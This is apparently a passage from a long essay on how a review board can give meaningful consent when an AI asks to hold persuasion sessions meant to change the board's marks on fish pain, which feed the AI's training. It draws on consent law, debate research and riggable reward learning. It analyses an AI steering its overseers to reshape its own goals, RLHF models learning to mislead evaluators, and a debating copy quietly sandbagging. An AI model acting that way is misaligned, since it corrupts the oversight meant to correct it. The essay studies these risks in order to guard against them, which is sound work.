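### Whether advice changes decisions

The Lords admitted that their procedure would not stop every husband from pressuring his wife. The little research on how advice works in practice is discouraging. *Commerce over Care* (Rowan, 2021) describes a 1990s study in which Belinda Fehlberg interviewed 22 people who had guaranteed someone else's debts, as well as debtors, lenders and 13 lawyers. The wives often felt they had no choice because their husbands needed the loans. Two people who had been obviously upset while signing said the solicitor in the room had simply carried on. One solicitor told Fehlberg that an English solicitor would pretend not to notice.

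Financial advice may not address what worries the person receiving it. Fehlberg, in *Stand by Your Man*, suggested that a wife might think less about the property than about what refusing to sign would do to her marriage, so she might not seek advice, or might not accept advice against signing.

Those interviews came before the 2001 procedure. Rowan later interviewed 28 solicitors who had advised or defended guarantors, and found that most seemed to give standardised, tick-box advice. She concludes that the decision did more for lenders than for guarantors. Another scholar had inferred from a fall in reported cases that banks were following the procedure and the old problems had gone away. Rowan replies that court reforms encouraging people to settle might also explain the fall.

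None of this research measures how many people changed their minds after taking advice, so the size of the effect is unknown. Fehlberg's and Rowan's interviews can explain why advice fails, but not how often.

The case of Mrs Etridge, the wife after whom the 2001 decision is named, illustrates the difficulty. *Royal Bank of Scotland Plc v Etridge (No 2)* (Auchmuty, 2010) is an imagined judgment by a legal scholar who would have decided her appeal differently. It recounts that the solicitor told the bank he had explained the documents to Mrs Etridge, when he had explained nothing. A court found the solicitors negligent but awarded her only nominal damages because it held that she would have signed anyway.

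The trial judge said something similar about Miss Allcard. He thought she would have rejected any advice against the gifts as a temptation of the devil. One of the appeal judges replied that nobody could know what she would have done, because she never had the chance to consider such advice. They may both have been right. If advice would have made no difference, receiving it wouldn't make a yes better evidence that the decision was wise. But a person who never had the chance to hear another view has less claim to have made the decision herself.

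So an adviser could add authority to the board's vote without adding much evidence. She could also make a poor permission look respectable, since the developer would have a signed statement that the members took advice. A reviewer should ask what she told the members and how they responded to her on earlier requests. If she has advised on thirty requests and no member has changed a vote or asked for different terms, her advice is probably a formality.

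Board members have an advantage over the wives, because they don't share a home or an income with the AI. But a solicitor usually understands a mortgage better than the husband does, whereas the AI would probably out-argue the board's adviser if the two disagreed in front of the members.

### An opponent of equal skill

One way to address that gap is to have a second AI argue against the first. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge who knows less than either. Each system answers the question, the two take turns making short statements, and training rewards whichever system the judge picks as the winner.

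The proposal depends on the assumption that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. Suppose one system says that no published experiment has ever found signs of pain in fish. Its opponent needs to produce only one such experiment, and the judge needs to check only that one. The liar has to keep its whole story consistent while an equally clever opponent looks for the weakest point. If this is right in general, honesty is the best strategy even when the judge is much weaker than the debaters.

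It may not be right in general. Some short, plausible falsehoods take an hour and some knowledge of statistics to refute. The judge has to understand the refutation, so an opponent that can identify the exact flaw in an argument may be unable to explain it to these twelve people.

Experimental results are fairly encouraging for questions with known answers. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had AI systems debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. AI judges scored 76%, up from 48%. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues asked people to judge factual claims about Covid-19 and climate change, on which many already had strong opinions. Accuracy was 4% to 10% higher when two AIs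 argued opposite sides than when a single AI advised them.

The debaters need not be equally skilled. Engels and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), rated AI systems on the Elo scale used in chess and estimated how often a weaker system could successfully oversee a stronger one. With a gap of 400 points, oversight by debate succeeded about 52% of the time. A chess player rated that far below an opponent would expect to score about 9%. Arguing for the right side seems to make up for some lack of skill, but a developer should not want to depend on oversight that works only about half the time.

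All these questions had a right answer that the researchers could look up. In the experiment with stories, the debaters could also quote the text, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. Nobody can look up whether a board should spend ten hours listening to an AI, and the members' own values are part of the question.

### When two persuaders cancel out

Even if two equally skilled persuaders cancel out each other's skill, the merits don't necessarily decide the outcome. An example with invented figures shows why. Suppose that an AI arguing alone wins 90% of the votes on requests that deserve a hearing and 80% of the votes on those that don't. A yes vote would raise a reviewer's confidence that a request deserves a hearing from 50% to only about 53%.

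Adding an equally skilled opponent would cancel out the persuader's skill, but the members' decisions would depend on the merits of the request only if they can follow the exchange. If they can, they might approve 70% of the deserving requests and 30% of the others, and a yes would raise the reviewer's confidence to 70%. If they can't, they might approve half of each, and a yes wouldn't change her confidence.

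The developer should steer the opponent towards points that board members can check. The opponent might say that 15 of the 24 disputed marks concern a single fish farm, which the board could review in an afternoon. It might show that the people in the AI's trials were much younger than the board members, or propose replacing the sessions with a report by an outside scientist. If the AI disputed any of these points, a member could find out who was right.

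One side may also have an easier job than the other. An opponent can quite easily frighten a cautious board by telling it that ten sessions will leave it under the AI's control, and the AI will have trouble proving otherwise. Refusal is the default, so a member who finds both sides convincing will probably vote no. If the two sides were equally skilled, the board would then refuse too often, turning down some cases that deserved a hearing. Other boards may be biased toward the AI, for instance if their members have worked happily with it for years and have never met its opponent.

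The opponent must argue against the hearing without arguing about fish. If it says that fish don't feel pain, the AI will reasonably want to reply, and the members will hear the debate before they have voted on whether to allow it. Whoever checks the AI's form should therefore remove both sides' arguments about fish. Some overlap will remain, since the chance that the AI is right is one reason to hear it. If the form includes a two-sentence summary of the AI's case, the opponent should get two sentences in reply.

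The members also need protection from the opponent, which is a very persuasive AI too. A live debate before the vote would expose them to twice as much persuasion as the talk that caused the trouble. Giving each side the same short form and one written reply, with a limit on the number of claims, would be safer. This loses some of the benefit of debate, because one reply may not expose a liar that ten would have. But most claims at this stage are about session numbers and trial results, which one reply is often enough to correct.

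### Advisers and opponents who aren't independent

The quickest way to get an opponent of equal skill is to copy the AI and tell the copy to argue the other side. But the copy would have the same gaps in its knowledge. If the first AI misreads one of its own trials, the copy will probably misread it in the same way and not object, and the board members will take its silence for agreement. Both may also have learned from the board's marks which phrases its twelve members like.

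A copy that shares the AI's opinion about fish might not try very hard either. It could make a respectable case, leave out the best objection and lose. Debate is supposed to work because each side tries to win, and a developer can't easily tell from a transcript whether the loser tried. An opponent that another company has trained to win such arguments would be better, though not fully independent, since companies train their systems on much of the same text and by similar methods.

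The House of Lords faced a milder version of this problem and allowed the wife's solicitor to act for her husband as well, partly because a second solicitor costs money and partly because a wife may prefer someone she knows. It acknowledged that such a solicitor might put her interests second without noticing. But while he advises her he owes his duty to her alone, he must stop if her interests conflict with her husband's, and she can sue him if he advises her badly. A second copy of the AI has no professional licence to lose and nobody can sue it, so the board has less reason to accept the same arrangement.

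An adviser who starts out independent may not stay independent. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, Sasaki and Inaba (2025) tested what happens when people watch an AI change its mind. They recruited 480 people in Japan to chat by text with an AI that urged them to eat regular or balanced meals. In three of the four groups, a second AI, called Yuu, joined the conversation as another listener.

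| Group (120 people each) | What Yuu did |
|---|---|
| No second AI | Yuu was absent. |
| Persuaded, after small talk | Yuu chatted with the participant first, began as a sceptic and agreed in the third of five rounds. |
| Persuaded, no small talk | Yuu began as a sceptic and agreed in the third round. |
| Never persuaded, after small talk | Yuu chatted with the participant first and stayed doubtful throughout. |

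Participants rated their eating habits on a five-point scale beforehand, and afterwards rated how they would like to eat. Among those who had chatted with Yuu first, the change was 0.63 points larger when Yuu gave in than when Yuu held out. When participants reviewed the conversation, they reported that their acceptance rose sharply in the third round, just as Yuu agreed.

The comparison with the first group, who had no second AI, doesn't show that the converted AI made people easier to persuade, although the paper's title suggests it did. People who saw a friendly Yuu give in changed by only about 0.27 points more than the first group, and that difference was not statistically significant. Where Yuu gave in without any small talk, people changed slightly less than the first group, but this difference wasn't significant either. A Yuu who held out had a clearer effect, reducing the change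 by 0.36 points compared with having no second AI. On this evidence, the board would mainly lose a sceptic's protection if its adviser gave in. Sasaki and Inaba haven't shown that the board would be worse off than with no adviser, although that remains possible if the members have come to like her.

Healthy eating is also an easy cause to promote because few people oppose it, and nobody in the experiment was deciding whether to let the persuader continue. The holdout was an AI instructed to stay doubtful, and it reduced people's interest in eating well, even though eating well was presumably good for them. A sceptic who never gives way will make a board less likely to approve good requests as well as bad ones.

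The board's adviser should therefore be allowed to change her mind. If she is hard to persuade and the AI persuades her, the members have learned something about the request. But they may follow her without knowing whether she found a good reason or just got tired. If she changes her advice, she should write down why, and a second adviser who has had no contact with the AI should comment before anyone votes.

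The developer could avoid most of this by having the adviser work only from the checked form and the AI's written answers, and submit her advice before she talks to the AI. She would then be harder to persuade, but would sometimes miss a weakness that ten minutes of questioning the AI would have exposed.

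## When to ask, and whether later agreement counts

The board voted right after the AI's opening talk, so an adviser could have done little to help. The developer could move the decision earlier, so that members decide how much persuasion to allow before the AI asks for permission. It could also let the sessions go ahead and ask the members afterwards whether they approve. The table shows what information the members would have at each point.

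| When the members decide | What they know about the sessions | How far the AI's case has influenced them |
|---|---|---|
| Before any request | Almost nothing, not even the subject | Hardly at all |
| When the AI makes its request | What the form tells them | As far as the request does |
| After the sessions | Everything | As far as ten sessions can |

Members learn more by waiting, but they learn most of it from the AI.

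### Rules made before anyone asks

Standing consent is permission or refusal that people fix in advance by a general rule. For example, someone who puts her phone number on the American do-not-call register has refused sales calls that nobody has made yet. No salesman talked her into this, because she decided before he rang. Likewise, if the members write a rule before the AI has asked for anything, the AI can't have used its case about fish to win that rule. They need to write it early, though, because after a year of working with the AI they may have picked up some of their ideas about what makes a reasonable request from it.

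The register works because people know what a sales call is like and lose little by missing one. The American register doesn't stop calls from political campaigns, charities or pollsters, so people who sign up don't have to decide in advance which opinions they are willing to hear. People can't judge an argument in advance as they can a sales call. If the board listed the subjects on which it would hear the AI, it would probably list those that already trouble its members, and a board that undervalues fish would be unlikely to include them.

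Standing permission is riskier than a standing refusal. Suppose the members agree in January that the AI may have ten sessions on any subject where it disputes twenty of their marks. They can't tell whether the subject will be fish or their own power to retrain the AI, and the AI can meet the condition by disputing more marks. They would also be picturing ordinary conversations, and Armstrong's ten-minute example is a reason not to assume the sessions would be like that. It would be safer for the members to set the procedure for requests in advance and vote on each request when it comes.

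### Tying oneself to the mast

A Ulysses contract binds someone against her own later wishes. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus (Ulysses in Latin) wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to tie him tighter if he begs to be let go. Psychiatrists use the name for a document that someone with bipolar disorder might sign while she is well, asking her doctors to treat her during her next manic episode even if she refuses at the time.

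The patient has usually had such episodes before, so she and her doctors know roughly what one looks like. A board member has never had ten sessions with this AI. If she finishes them wanting to give fish more weight, nobody can tell from that alone whether she has learned something or been misled, and a contract to ignore her new opinion would block the change in either case.

Odysseus, however, did listen, but he limited what he could do while listening, and the board could copy that. Nine members could attend the sessions under a rule that none of them marks answers about fish until three months after the last session. The other three would stay away and do that marking in the meantime. They would be like the crew, who had wax in their ears and so had no wish to steer towards the Sirens.

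The board's rule should expire, just as the crew untied Odysseus once the ship was past the danger. Otherwise, a board that was wrong about fish would never act on what it had learned.

### The recruit who learns too late

Richard Delgado, an American law professor, argued in 1977, and again in *Religious Totalism as Slavery* (1980–81), that some religious groups recruit in a way that prevents valid consent. Consent normally requires both knowledge and capacity, but for these recruits, in Delgado's words, "when capacity is high, knowledge is low", and the reverse. When a recruit first meets the group, he can think clearly but doesn't know who has invited him or what they want. The group tells him weeks later, after isolation, lack of sleep, poor food and guilt have weakened his ability to decide.

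The board's AI won't deprive anyone of food or sleep, and it can close part of the gap by making its request honestly. But a milder version of the problem would remain. After seven sessions, a member can reason as well as before and knows what the sessions are like, but she now judges them partly by values the AI has encouraged.

The Supreme Court of California's *Molko v. Holy Spirit Assn* (1988) dealt with two recruits whose experience closely matched Delgado's description. In January 1979, two strangers approached one of them, David Molko, a 27-year-old law graduate, at a bus stop in San Francisco and invited him to dinner. He asked whether they had a religious connection, and they said no, though they belonged to Sun Myung Moon's Unification Church. That night Molko went with the group to a farm, where lectures, exercise and discussions filled every day and a member accompanied him wherever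 he walked. He learned the group's identity on the twelfth day. Members explained that people who had heard bad stories about the Church tended not to listen if they knew its name first. Molko stayed, later gave the Church $6,000 and became a formal member.

Tracy Leal, who was 19, asked repeatedly whether the group were "Moonies". They told her the truth after 22 days, and she also stayed and joined. Both left after deprogrammers abducted them and argued them out of their new beliefs, and both then sued.

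The Church accepted for the purposes of argument that it had lied, but contended that the lie no longer mattered because both recruits knew the truth before they joined. The recruits replied that by then the Church had made them incapable of refusing. Six of the seven judges held that this was a question for a trial, and allowed claims for fraud, emotional distress and the return of Molko's $6,000. They rejected Leal's claim for false imprisonment because it rested on the Church's warnings of damnation, which the constitution protects as religious speech. The court did not decide whether the Church had brainwashed the recruits, or even whether brainwashing exists, since experts disagreed.

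The ruling matters for a persuader that discloses its aims late. If the AI had asked for ten sessions on "environmental questions" and revealed in the fourth that it wanted to change how the board marks answers about fish, the members' decision to carry on wouldn't automatically make the original vote valid consent. The ruling is a much weaker argument against an AI that was open from the start, because the court saw the recruits' position as quite different from that of a novice who enters a monastery knowing that it will put her under strong influence.

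Delgado had also proposed that missionaries obtain informed consent before trying to convert anyone, which is close to the rule that the AI must ask the board. The court thought that making a religious group explain itself in advance would burden it more than letting deceived recruits sue. A developer doesn't have to protect its AI's freedom of religion, so it can choose the stricter rule.

### The objection from religious freedom

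Justice Anderson, who dissented on the claims that the majority allowed, thought that no court could ask whether a conversion came from faith or from brainwashing without passing judgement on the faith. He also thought the recruits had shown that they could think for themselves. Molko had threatened to hit a member who was following him, and still doubted that Moon was the Messiah. Leal had been looking for affection and a community, and found both. Anderson thought that a convert who discovers the deception and is still able to weigh the commitment can adopt the beliefs as his own.

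Scholars of religion made related complaints about the idea of cult brainwashing. *The Fact Pattern behind the Deprogramming Controversy* accuses the anti-cult movement of treating converts as if they had no motives of their own. In *Constructing cultist mind control*, Robbins observes that once critics describe a conversion as coerced, they no longer have to answer the convert's claim to religious freedom.

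A reviewer could treat the board's members in the same way. If she regards everyone who comes to agree with the AI as a victim of its skill, she will never take their agreement seriously, and the board's old opinion of fish will stand by default. The argument about circular consent could easily lead to this mistake.

The majority in *Molko* had a partial answer. An earlier California case involved parents who wanted control over their adult children to remove them from the Church against the children's wishes. Molko and Leal, however, were former members who complained that they had been lied to about who had invited them. The court could examine that complaint without asking whether anyone's faith was real. A reviewer can likewise check what the AI disclosed and when, and whether the members could leave, without deciding whether their new opinions are authentic.

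### The right to cancel

Delgado's list of possible remedies includes a compulsory cooling-off period. American consumers have had one for decades. They can cancel certain contracts, particularly those signed at home, within three days, by which time the salesman's influence should have worn off.

Customers rarely use their right to cancel. Research assistants for Sovern's *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (2014) telephoned 1,875 businesses, mostly home improvement contractors, and 200 agreed to answer questions. Among the 155 that gave customers written notice of the right to cancel, 35% said that customers never canceled within the three days, and another 29% said that fewer than 1% did. These are the sellers' own estimates, and the more aggressive sellers may have declined to take part.

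Cancellations may be rare because most customers are content. In a 1981 survey of more than 1,400 consumers that Sovern describes, no buyer had used the cooling-off period, but only 28 were less than very satisfied. Most of those 28 had done nothing about it, and some said they hadn't wanted to offend the salesperson. About 82% of the buyers did not receive their orders until the three days were over, so they had learned little that might change their minds. The Federal Trade Commission has since reviewed its three-day rule, found it still useful, and kept it.

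A three-day wait between the board's vote and the first session would have the same weakness. It would give the members time to recover from a persuasive request, but they still wouldn't know what the sessions were like. They need a pause after one or two sessions as well.

Buyers seem more likely to use their right to cancel when they hear about it. Among sellers who gave only a written notice, 53% said that nobody ever cancelled, compared with 27% of those who also mentioned the right aloud. The sellers weren't a random sample of either practice, so other differences between them might explain part of the gap. But one seller admitted to keeping quiet because mentioning the right might "induce a cancellation". The board's clerk, rather than the AI, should announce each chance to stop.

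Sovern's explanations for the low numbers are also worrying for a board. In one experiment, researchers gave people either a coffee mug or a chocolate bar at random, and about nine in ten in each group refused to swap. In other experiments, people held on to beliefs after learning that the evidence for them was worthless. If the AI's best argument turned out to rest on a bad study, some members would probably keep the opinion anyway.

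Buyers have to act to cancel, so a different default might help more than a longer wait. Sovern mentions a model law from 1970 under which people who bought something away from the seller's premises would owe nothing unless they later confirmed the purchase in writing. The board's permission could similarly lapse after two sessions unless the members voted for more. Members who felt awkward about stopping the AI would then not have to do anything to stop it.

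### Approval that the persuasion produced

The AI's defenders might say that none of this matters if the members are glad afterwards. Some philosophers have thought that this kind of later endorsement can justify interfering with people. In *Paternalism* (1972), Gerald Dworkin describes a parent's restrictions as a wager that the child will eventually see their wisdom. He calls this "future-oriented consent" because it depends on what the child will come to welcome. For example, a boy whose mother makes him learn to swim may complain all summer and thank her when he is twenty.

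In *Justifying Paternalism* (1977), Carter developed the idea into a condition for interfering with someone for her own good. Roughly, the person must agree beforehand, agree afterwards, or be disposed to agree if asked. Eric Chwang, who defends the idea of subsequent consent, acknowledges that critics found many faults in Carter's version. *The Duty Against Paternalism* allows interference only with consent, though the consent may come afterwards.

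These theories concern interference for a person's own benefit. The AI wants to change the members' views for the sake of fish, and other people will live with the effects on its training. Even if all twelve members later sincerely thanked the AI, they couldn't consent for those people.

A more basic objection is that an intervention can produce the approval that is supposed to justify it. A hypnotist could tell a woman in a trance to wake up grateful. Defenders of later endorsement can reply that approval doesn't count if the intervention caused it, which excludes the hypnotist's case. The swimmer's approval passes this test fairly well, since he can judge the lessons by the pleasure and safety they have given him. But a member who comes to believe that the board has neglected terrible suffering will naturally be glad that someone told her, so her approval of the sessions follows almost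 automatically from their success in persuading her, whether or not the AI was right.

Delgado noticed a similar problem with converts, who may excuse or even praise what the group did to them. People who have left are not reliable witnesses either, because the group can dismiss them as malcontents or as products of deprogramming. Molko rejected the Church only after three days with deprogrammers, so other people had influenced his later opinion too. Delgado proposed ignoring the convert's opinion and asking whether the group had in effect enslaved him, since the law would not allow slavery even if the slave approved.

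An experiment from April 2026 shows how little later choices can reveal about earlier influence. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 frequent e-book readers choose a book from a large catalogue to receive. The researchers had secretly picked a random fifth of the books to promote. Some people used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot.

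| How the shop promoted the books | Readers who chose a promoted book |
|---|---|
| The search page put them near the top | 22.4% |
| The chatbot showed them first, described neutrally | 26.8% |
| The chatbot tried to persuade readers to pick them | 61.2% |
| The chatbot did the same, with a warning and a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% |
| The chatbot tried to persuade readers without their noticing | 40.7% |

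Readers could then keep their book or take a dollar. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, and the groups did not differ significantly. The researchers then revealed which books they had promoted and offered the choice again. The share who kept the book fell by about five percentage points in the groups that the chatbot had tried to persuade, and by about one point in the search group, which could have been chance.

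Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots created real conviction. That is true of the readers who kept their books, most of whom did so even after learning about the promotion. But most readers in every group preferred the dollar from the start, so the experiment doesn't show that people in general remained convinced by the chatbot. Readers also kept their books at similar rates whether or not a chatbot had promoted them, which matters more for a reviewer. If a reviewer knew only that someone had kept her book, he could infer almost nothing about whether the chatbot had influenced her choice.

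The warning lowered the share who chose a promoted book by 5.7 points, too little to rule out chance. The fixed form's line about the AI's likely effect is still worth including because members are entitled to know, but it probably won't protect them much during the sessions.

Persuading someone to choose a book is easier to defend than changing their moral view. The researchers picked the promoted books at random, so those books were no worse on average than the rest. Many readers would have been equally happy with several of them, so someone who keeps a promoted book may not be making a mistake. But a board that the AI has talked into a false view of fish is mistaken even if it is content with that view.

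Later regret can be more informative than later approval. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of members endorse the sessions afterwards if the AI was right, and 85% do so if it was wrong. A reviewer who began 50% confident that the AI was right would be only about 51% confident after hearing that a member approved, but would drop to 40% after hearing that a member disapproved. This assumes that nobody has tried to change the member's opinion in the meantime, as the deprogrammers did with Molko.

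Later disapproval also has more force as a decision than later approval. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* describes someone stopped from crossing an unsafe bridge who condemns the interference afterwards. His complaint makes any further interference wrong, though not the original interference. The board could adopt the same asymmetry, so that a member's later objection would end her part in the sessions but her later approval wouldn't make up for a defective vote.

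### A schedule for the board

The board could combine these ideas in a schedule like the one below, with nine members attending the sessions and three staying out. The numbers are only suggestions.

| When | What happens | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Before new members start work with the AI | They agree on the procedure for all requests. | The AI shaping the rules to suit a request it already has in mind. |
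| Day 1 | The clerk hands out the form, and the AI stops raising the subject. | An answer on the spot. |
| Days 2 to 14 | Members see their adviser and read the opponent's reply. Lots decide which three will stay out if the board says yes. | A one-sided decision, and the AI choosing its own audience. |
| Day 15 | All twelve vote on paper in a room without the AI, which learns only the result. Seven votes allow two sessions. | Pressure during the vote, and later approaches to members who wavered. |
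| After sessions 2 and 6 | The sessions stop for two weeks, and the permission lapses unless the board votes to renew it. | Carrying on out of habit or politeness. |
| At any time | A member may leave without giving a reason, and keeps her seat on the board. | Staying for fear of offending someone. |
| From session 1 until three months after the last | Only the three who stayed out mark answers about fish. | An immediate loss of the board's check on the AI. |
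| Six months after the last session | Members record what they think of the sessions. Approval doesn't count as permission for the past or for new sessions. | The AI's defenders using later endorsement to excuse a bad vote. |

The renewal votes raise Delgado's problem again in a smaller form. By the end of the second session, the nine who attended know what the sessions are like but have already heard part of the argument. The three who stayed out still judge by their earlier standards, though with less knowledge of the sessions. The board could therefore require seven votes to renew, including at least two from those three. A renewal would then need support both from members who know the sessions firsthand and from members whose opinions the sessions haven't influenced. Before the vote, the adviser should give the three a short account of how the sessions have gone, without the arguments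 about fish.

This will fail if the nine repeat the AI's case to the other three. The board can forbid that, but twelve people who work together will find the rule hard to keep for months. If the developer can afford it, the three could come from a separate panel that the nine don't know.

The members would achieve little by just waiting out the three months after the last session. In Teng and colleagues' experiment, moral ratings hadn't drifted back after two weeks, so the AI's influence may not wear off by itself. The members should use the time to hear from people who disagree with the AI and to check its main claims before deciding how they want to mark answers about fish.

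The process could take most of a year, which is a harmful delay if the AI is right about fish. A developer in a hurry could shorten the waits but should keep the rule that permission lapses after two sessions, because a new vote takes the board only an afternoon and gives members a chance to stop before the AI has presented most of its case.

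## How to measure whether a yes was independent

A board could follow that schedule to the letter and still not know how much its votes are worth. That depends partly on how the members would have voted on a worse request, which the minutes of a single vote don't record. The likelihood ratio puts a number on it:

P(yes | the case deserves a hearing) ÷ P(yes | the case does not deserve a hearing)

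P stands for probability, and the vertical bar means "given that". A reviewer who learns of a yes multiplies her earlier odds by this ratio. If she began at even odds and the ratio is 3, she ends at 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. A ratio of 1 leaves her odds unchanged.

### Fewer approvals, more information

Suppose a very skilled persuader and a clerk with a plain script take the same requests to the board. The percentages in the first two rows are invented, and the rest follow from them.

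| | Very skilled persuader | Plain scripted request |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, if the case deserves a hearing | 98% | 60% |
| Yes, if it does not | 95% | 20% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.03 | 3 |
| Reviewer's confidence after a yes, starting from 50% | 51% | 75% |
| Her confidence after a no | 29% | 33% |

The skilled persuader gets far more approvals, but those approvals are nearly worthless as evidence. So a developer shouldn't treat a high consent rate as a sign that the procedure is working.

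A low approval rate isn't good in itself either, since a board that approved 20% of requests whatever their merits would have a ratio of 1. The plain script also has a drawback that the ratio doesn't show. Out of 50 deserving requests, the board turns away 20 when the clerk asks and only one when the skilled persuader does. If the AI is right about fish, its request could easily be among the 20. Someone judging a permission already given mostly needs the ratio, but a designer needs to look at both percentages.

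### The prosecutor and the rational judge

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) showed in *Bayesian Persuasion* that even perfectly rational members might gain nothing from listening to a skilled persuader. In their example, a prosecutor wants every defendant convicted, and a judge wants to reach the right verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so without evidence she acquits everybody. The prosecutor decides what to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order, and he is legally required to report the full result honestly.

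If 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, a perfect investigation would get the prosecutor 30 convictions. He can get 60 with a flawed investigation that implicates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows how he designed it and works out that an implicated defendant is exactly as likely to be guilty as innocent, which is enough for her to convict.

The judge is right about the 30 guilty defendants and the 40 she acquits, or 70% of the time. She would be right just as often if she ignored the evidence and acquitted everyone. The evidence is informative (its likelihood ratio is 7/3), but the prosecutor gives her just enough of it to change her verdict.

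Honest entries on the form and clear-headed board members are therefore not enough if the AI chooses what to find out. The form reports, for example, how many people the AI persuaded in trials. An AI that designed those trials could make them informative enough to win a yes but vague enough that weak cases get one too. That is why the developer should decide what the trials measure and who takes part.

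The example also suggests that a board gains from announcing a high standard in advance. If the judge would convict only at 75% confidence, the prosecutor's best investigation would implicate just 10 of the innocent defendants, and the judge would be right 90% of the time. But the judge has to keep to that standard even when a defendant looks 60% likely to be guilty. A board could put a similar standard in its standing rules, perhaps by requiring nine votes instead of seven, though a vote count is only a rough substitute for a level of confidence.

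Several of the assumptions fit the board badly. The judge and the prosecutor start with the same estimate of guilt, but the AI and the board disagree from the start. The judge knows exactly how the prosecutor designed his investigation, but the members may not know how many trials the AI ran before the one it reported, and no law makes the AI report everything. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* drops the assumption of honest reporting. In its example, a central bank sometimes publishes its own findings and sometimes whatever the country's leader wants, and investors can't tell which they are reading. If an official report is favourable 75% of the time in good conditions and 25% of the time in bad, its ratio is 3. If the leader dictates a favourable report half the time, the ratio falls to 1.4. The same problem arises with a clerk whom the AI has sometimes won over.

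The judge is also a better reasoner than any board member. The evidence may not help her, but on average it can't make her worse off, whereas real people can end up worse off. In *When Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people took an online quiz for a reward while a persuader pushed them towards a right or a wrong answer. The AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive than humans with an incentive to persuade, whether the answer was right or wrong, and it lowered people's accuracy when it argued for wrong answers.

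A reviewer who knows only how often the board says yes can infer very little about how many requests deserved a hearing. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) gives the example of a prosecutor who knows that a court convicts 40% of defendants and wants to know how many are guilty. If the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least 50% likely, the answer could be as low as 20%, with half of the convicted defendants guilty and all of the acquitted ones innocent. It could also be close to 70%, with all of the convicted defendants guilty and almost half of the acquitted ones guilty too.

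### An AI whose goal depends on the answers

The prosecutor's goal stays the same whatever the judge decides, but the board's decisions go into the AI's training and help shape its goals. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) studied agents that learn a goal from people while already pursuing it. Such an agent has a reason to steer the people it learns from.

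Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whatever goal the parent names. Being a banker is easier, so the child can score 10 points if the goal is banking and only 1 if it is medicine. If both parents would give the same answer, the child learns something by asking either of them. But if the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask. They call a learning process like this riggable.

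The formal condition concerns this sum:

Σ P(hₙ | hₘ, π, ξ) × e(hₙ)

Here hₘ is the history so far, everything the agent has done and observed, and the sum runs over every complete history hₙ that could follow. The agent's policy π is its rule for choosing actions, and ξ is its initial estimate of what the world is like. A reward function is a rule for scoring outcomes, and e(hₙ) is the average of the reward functions the agent might have learned by the end of hₙ, weighted by their probabilities. The process is unriggable if, for every hₘ, the sum is the same for every policy π, which means that nothing the agent does can change the goal it should expect, on average, to end up with.

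A riggable process can produce strange behaviour. If asking the mother loses the child a point under either goal, the child still asks her, because 9 points as a banker is better than 1 as a doctor. In a simulation on a small grid, an agent that could already predict the mother would say "banker" still went to ask her before collecting its money, because only an answer it had received would settle its goal. When both parents would have said "doctor", it avoided them and went straight for the money.

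Like the child, an AI that aims at whatever the board will approve after ten sessions can either satisfy the members' present standards or first talk them into standards that are easier to satisfy. Real systems may not plan this, but training can still push them toward it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to produce answers that people would approve of, without telling it to mislead anyone. They then gave evaluators three minutes to check each answer about a long passage. The training barely improved the answers, but the evaluators' approval of wrong ones rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one training signal and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another.

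An unriggable process can still be manipulated, because the condition constrains only averages. In another of Armstrong and colleagues' examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it earns one by losing, which is much easier. Each colour still has a 50% chance of being the one it wants to win, so the process counts as unriggable even though the agent has reversed its goal. An AI could likewise leave the board's overall approval rate at 40% while getting its worst requests approved and its best ones refused. A reviewer would notice this only by measuring the approval rates for good and bad requests separately, as the likelihood ratio does.

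Armstrong and colleagues therefore prefer a stricter condition, under which the goal depends only on facts outside the agent's control and people's answers only reveal those facts. One way to meet it is to tell the agent to pursue whatever goal people would have written down if nobody had switched it on. The agent could still write down a goal itself, but it would gain nothing. The three board members who stay out of the sessions serve a similar purpose, since their marks show roughly what the board would have said without the sessions. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, and a board that may revise its standards at any time is such a process.

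*The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises results showing that an agent loses its incentive to tamper with its reward if it judges future outcomes by its current goal, or by what people would have said without its influence. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, are less optimistic. They count an AI as influencing someone if her values develop differently than they would have if the AI had done nothing. They compare eight goals a developer might give an AI and find flaws in all of them. An AI that serves people's final values is free to change those values. One that serves their initial values may lock them in, and can still influence people as a side effect of its methods. The most cautious goal allows only what every version of the person, before and after any influence, would consider at least as good as inaction. In some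 of their examples, only inaction passes that test. A board that used it would need both its present members and the members they might become to prefer the sessions, and would probably hear very few requests.

### What people accept from an AI that is wrong

To calculate a likelihood ratio from real data, we need to know how often a persuader succeeds when it is right and how often it succeeds when it is wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) measured both rates in four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions, for up to five minutes each, with an adviser that argued for an assigned answer. The table shows how often participants adopted the adviser's answer in conversations where they had initially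 disagreed with it.

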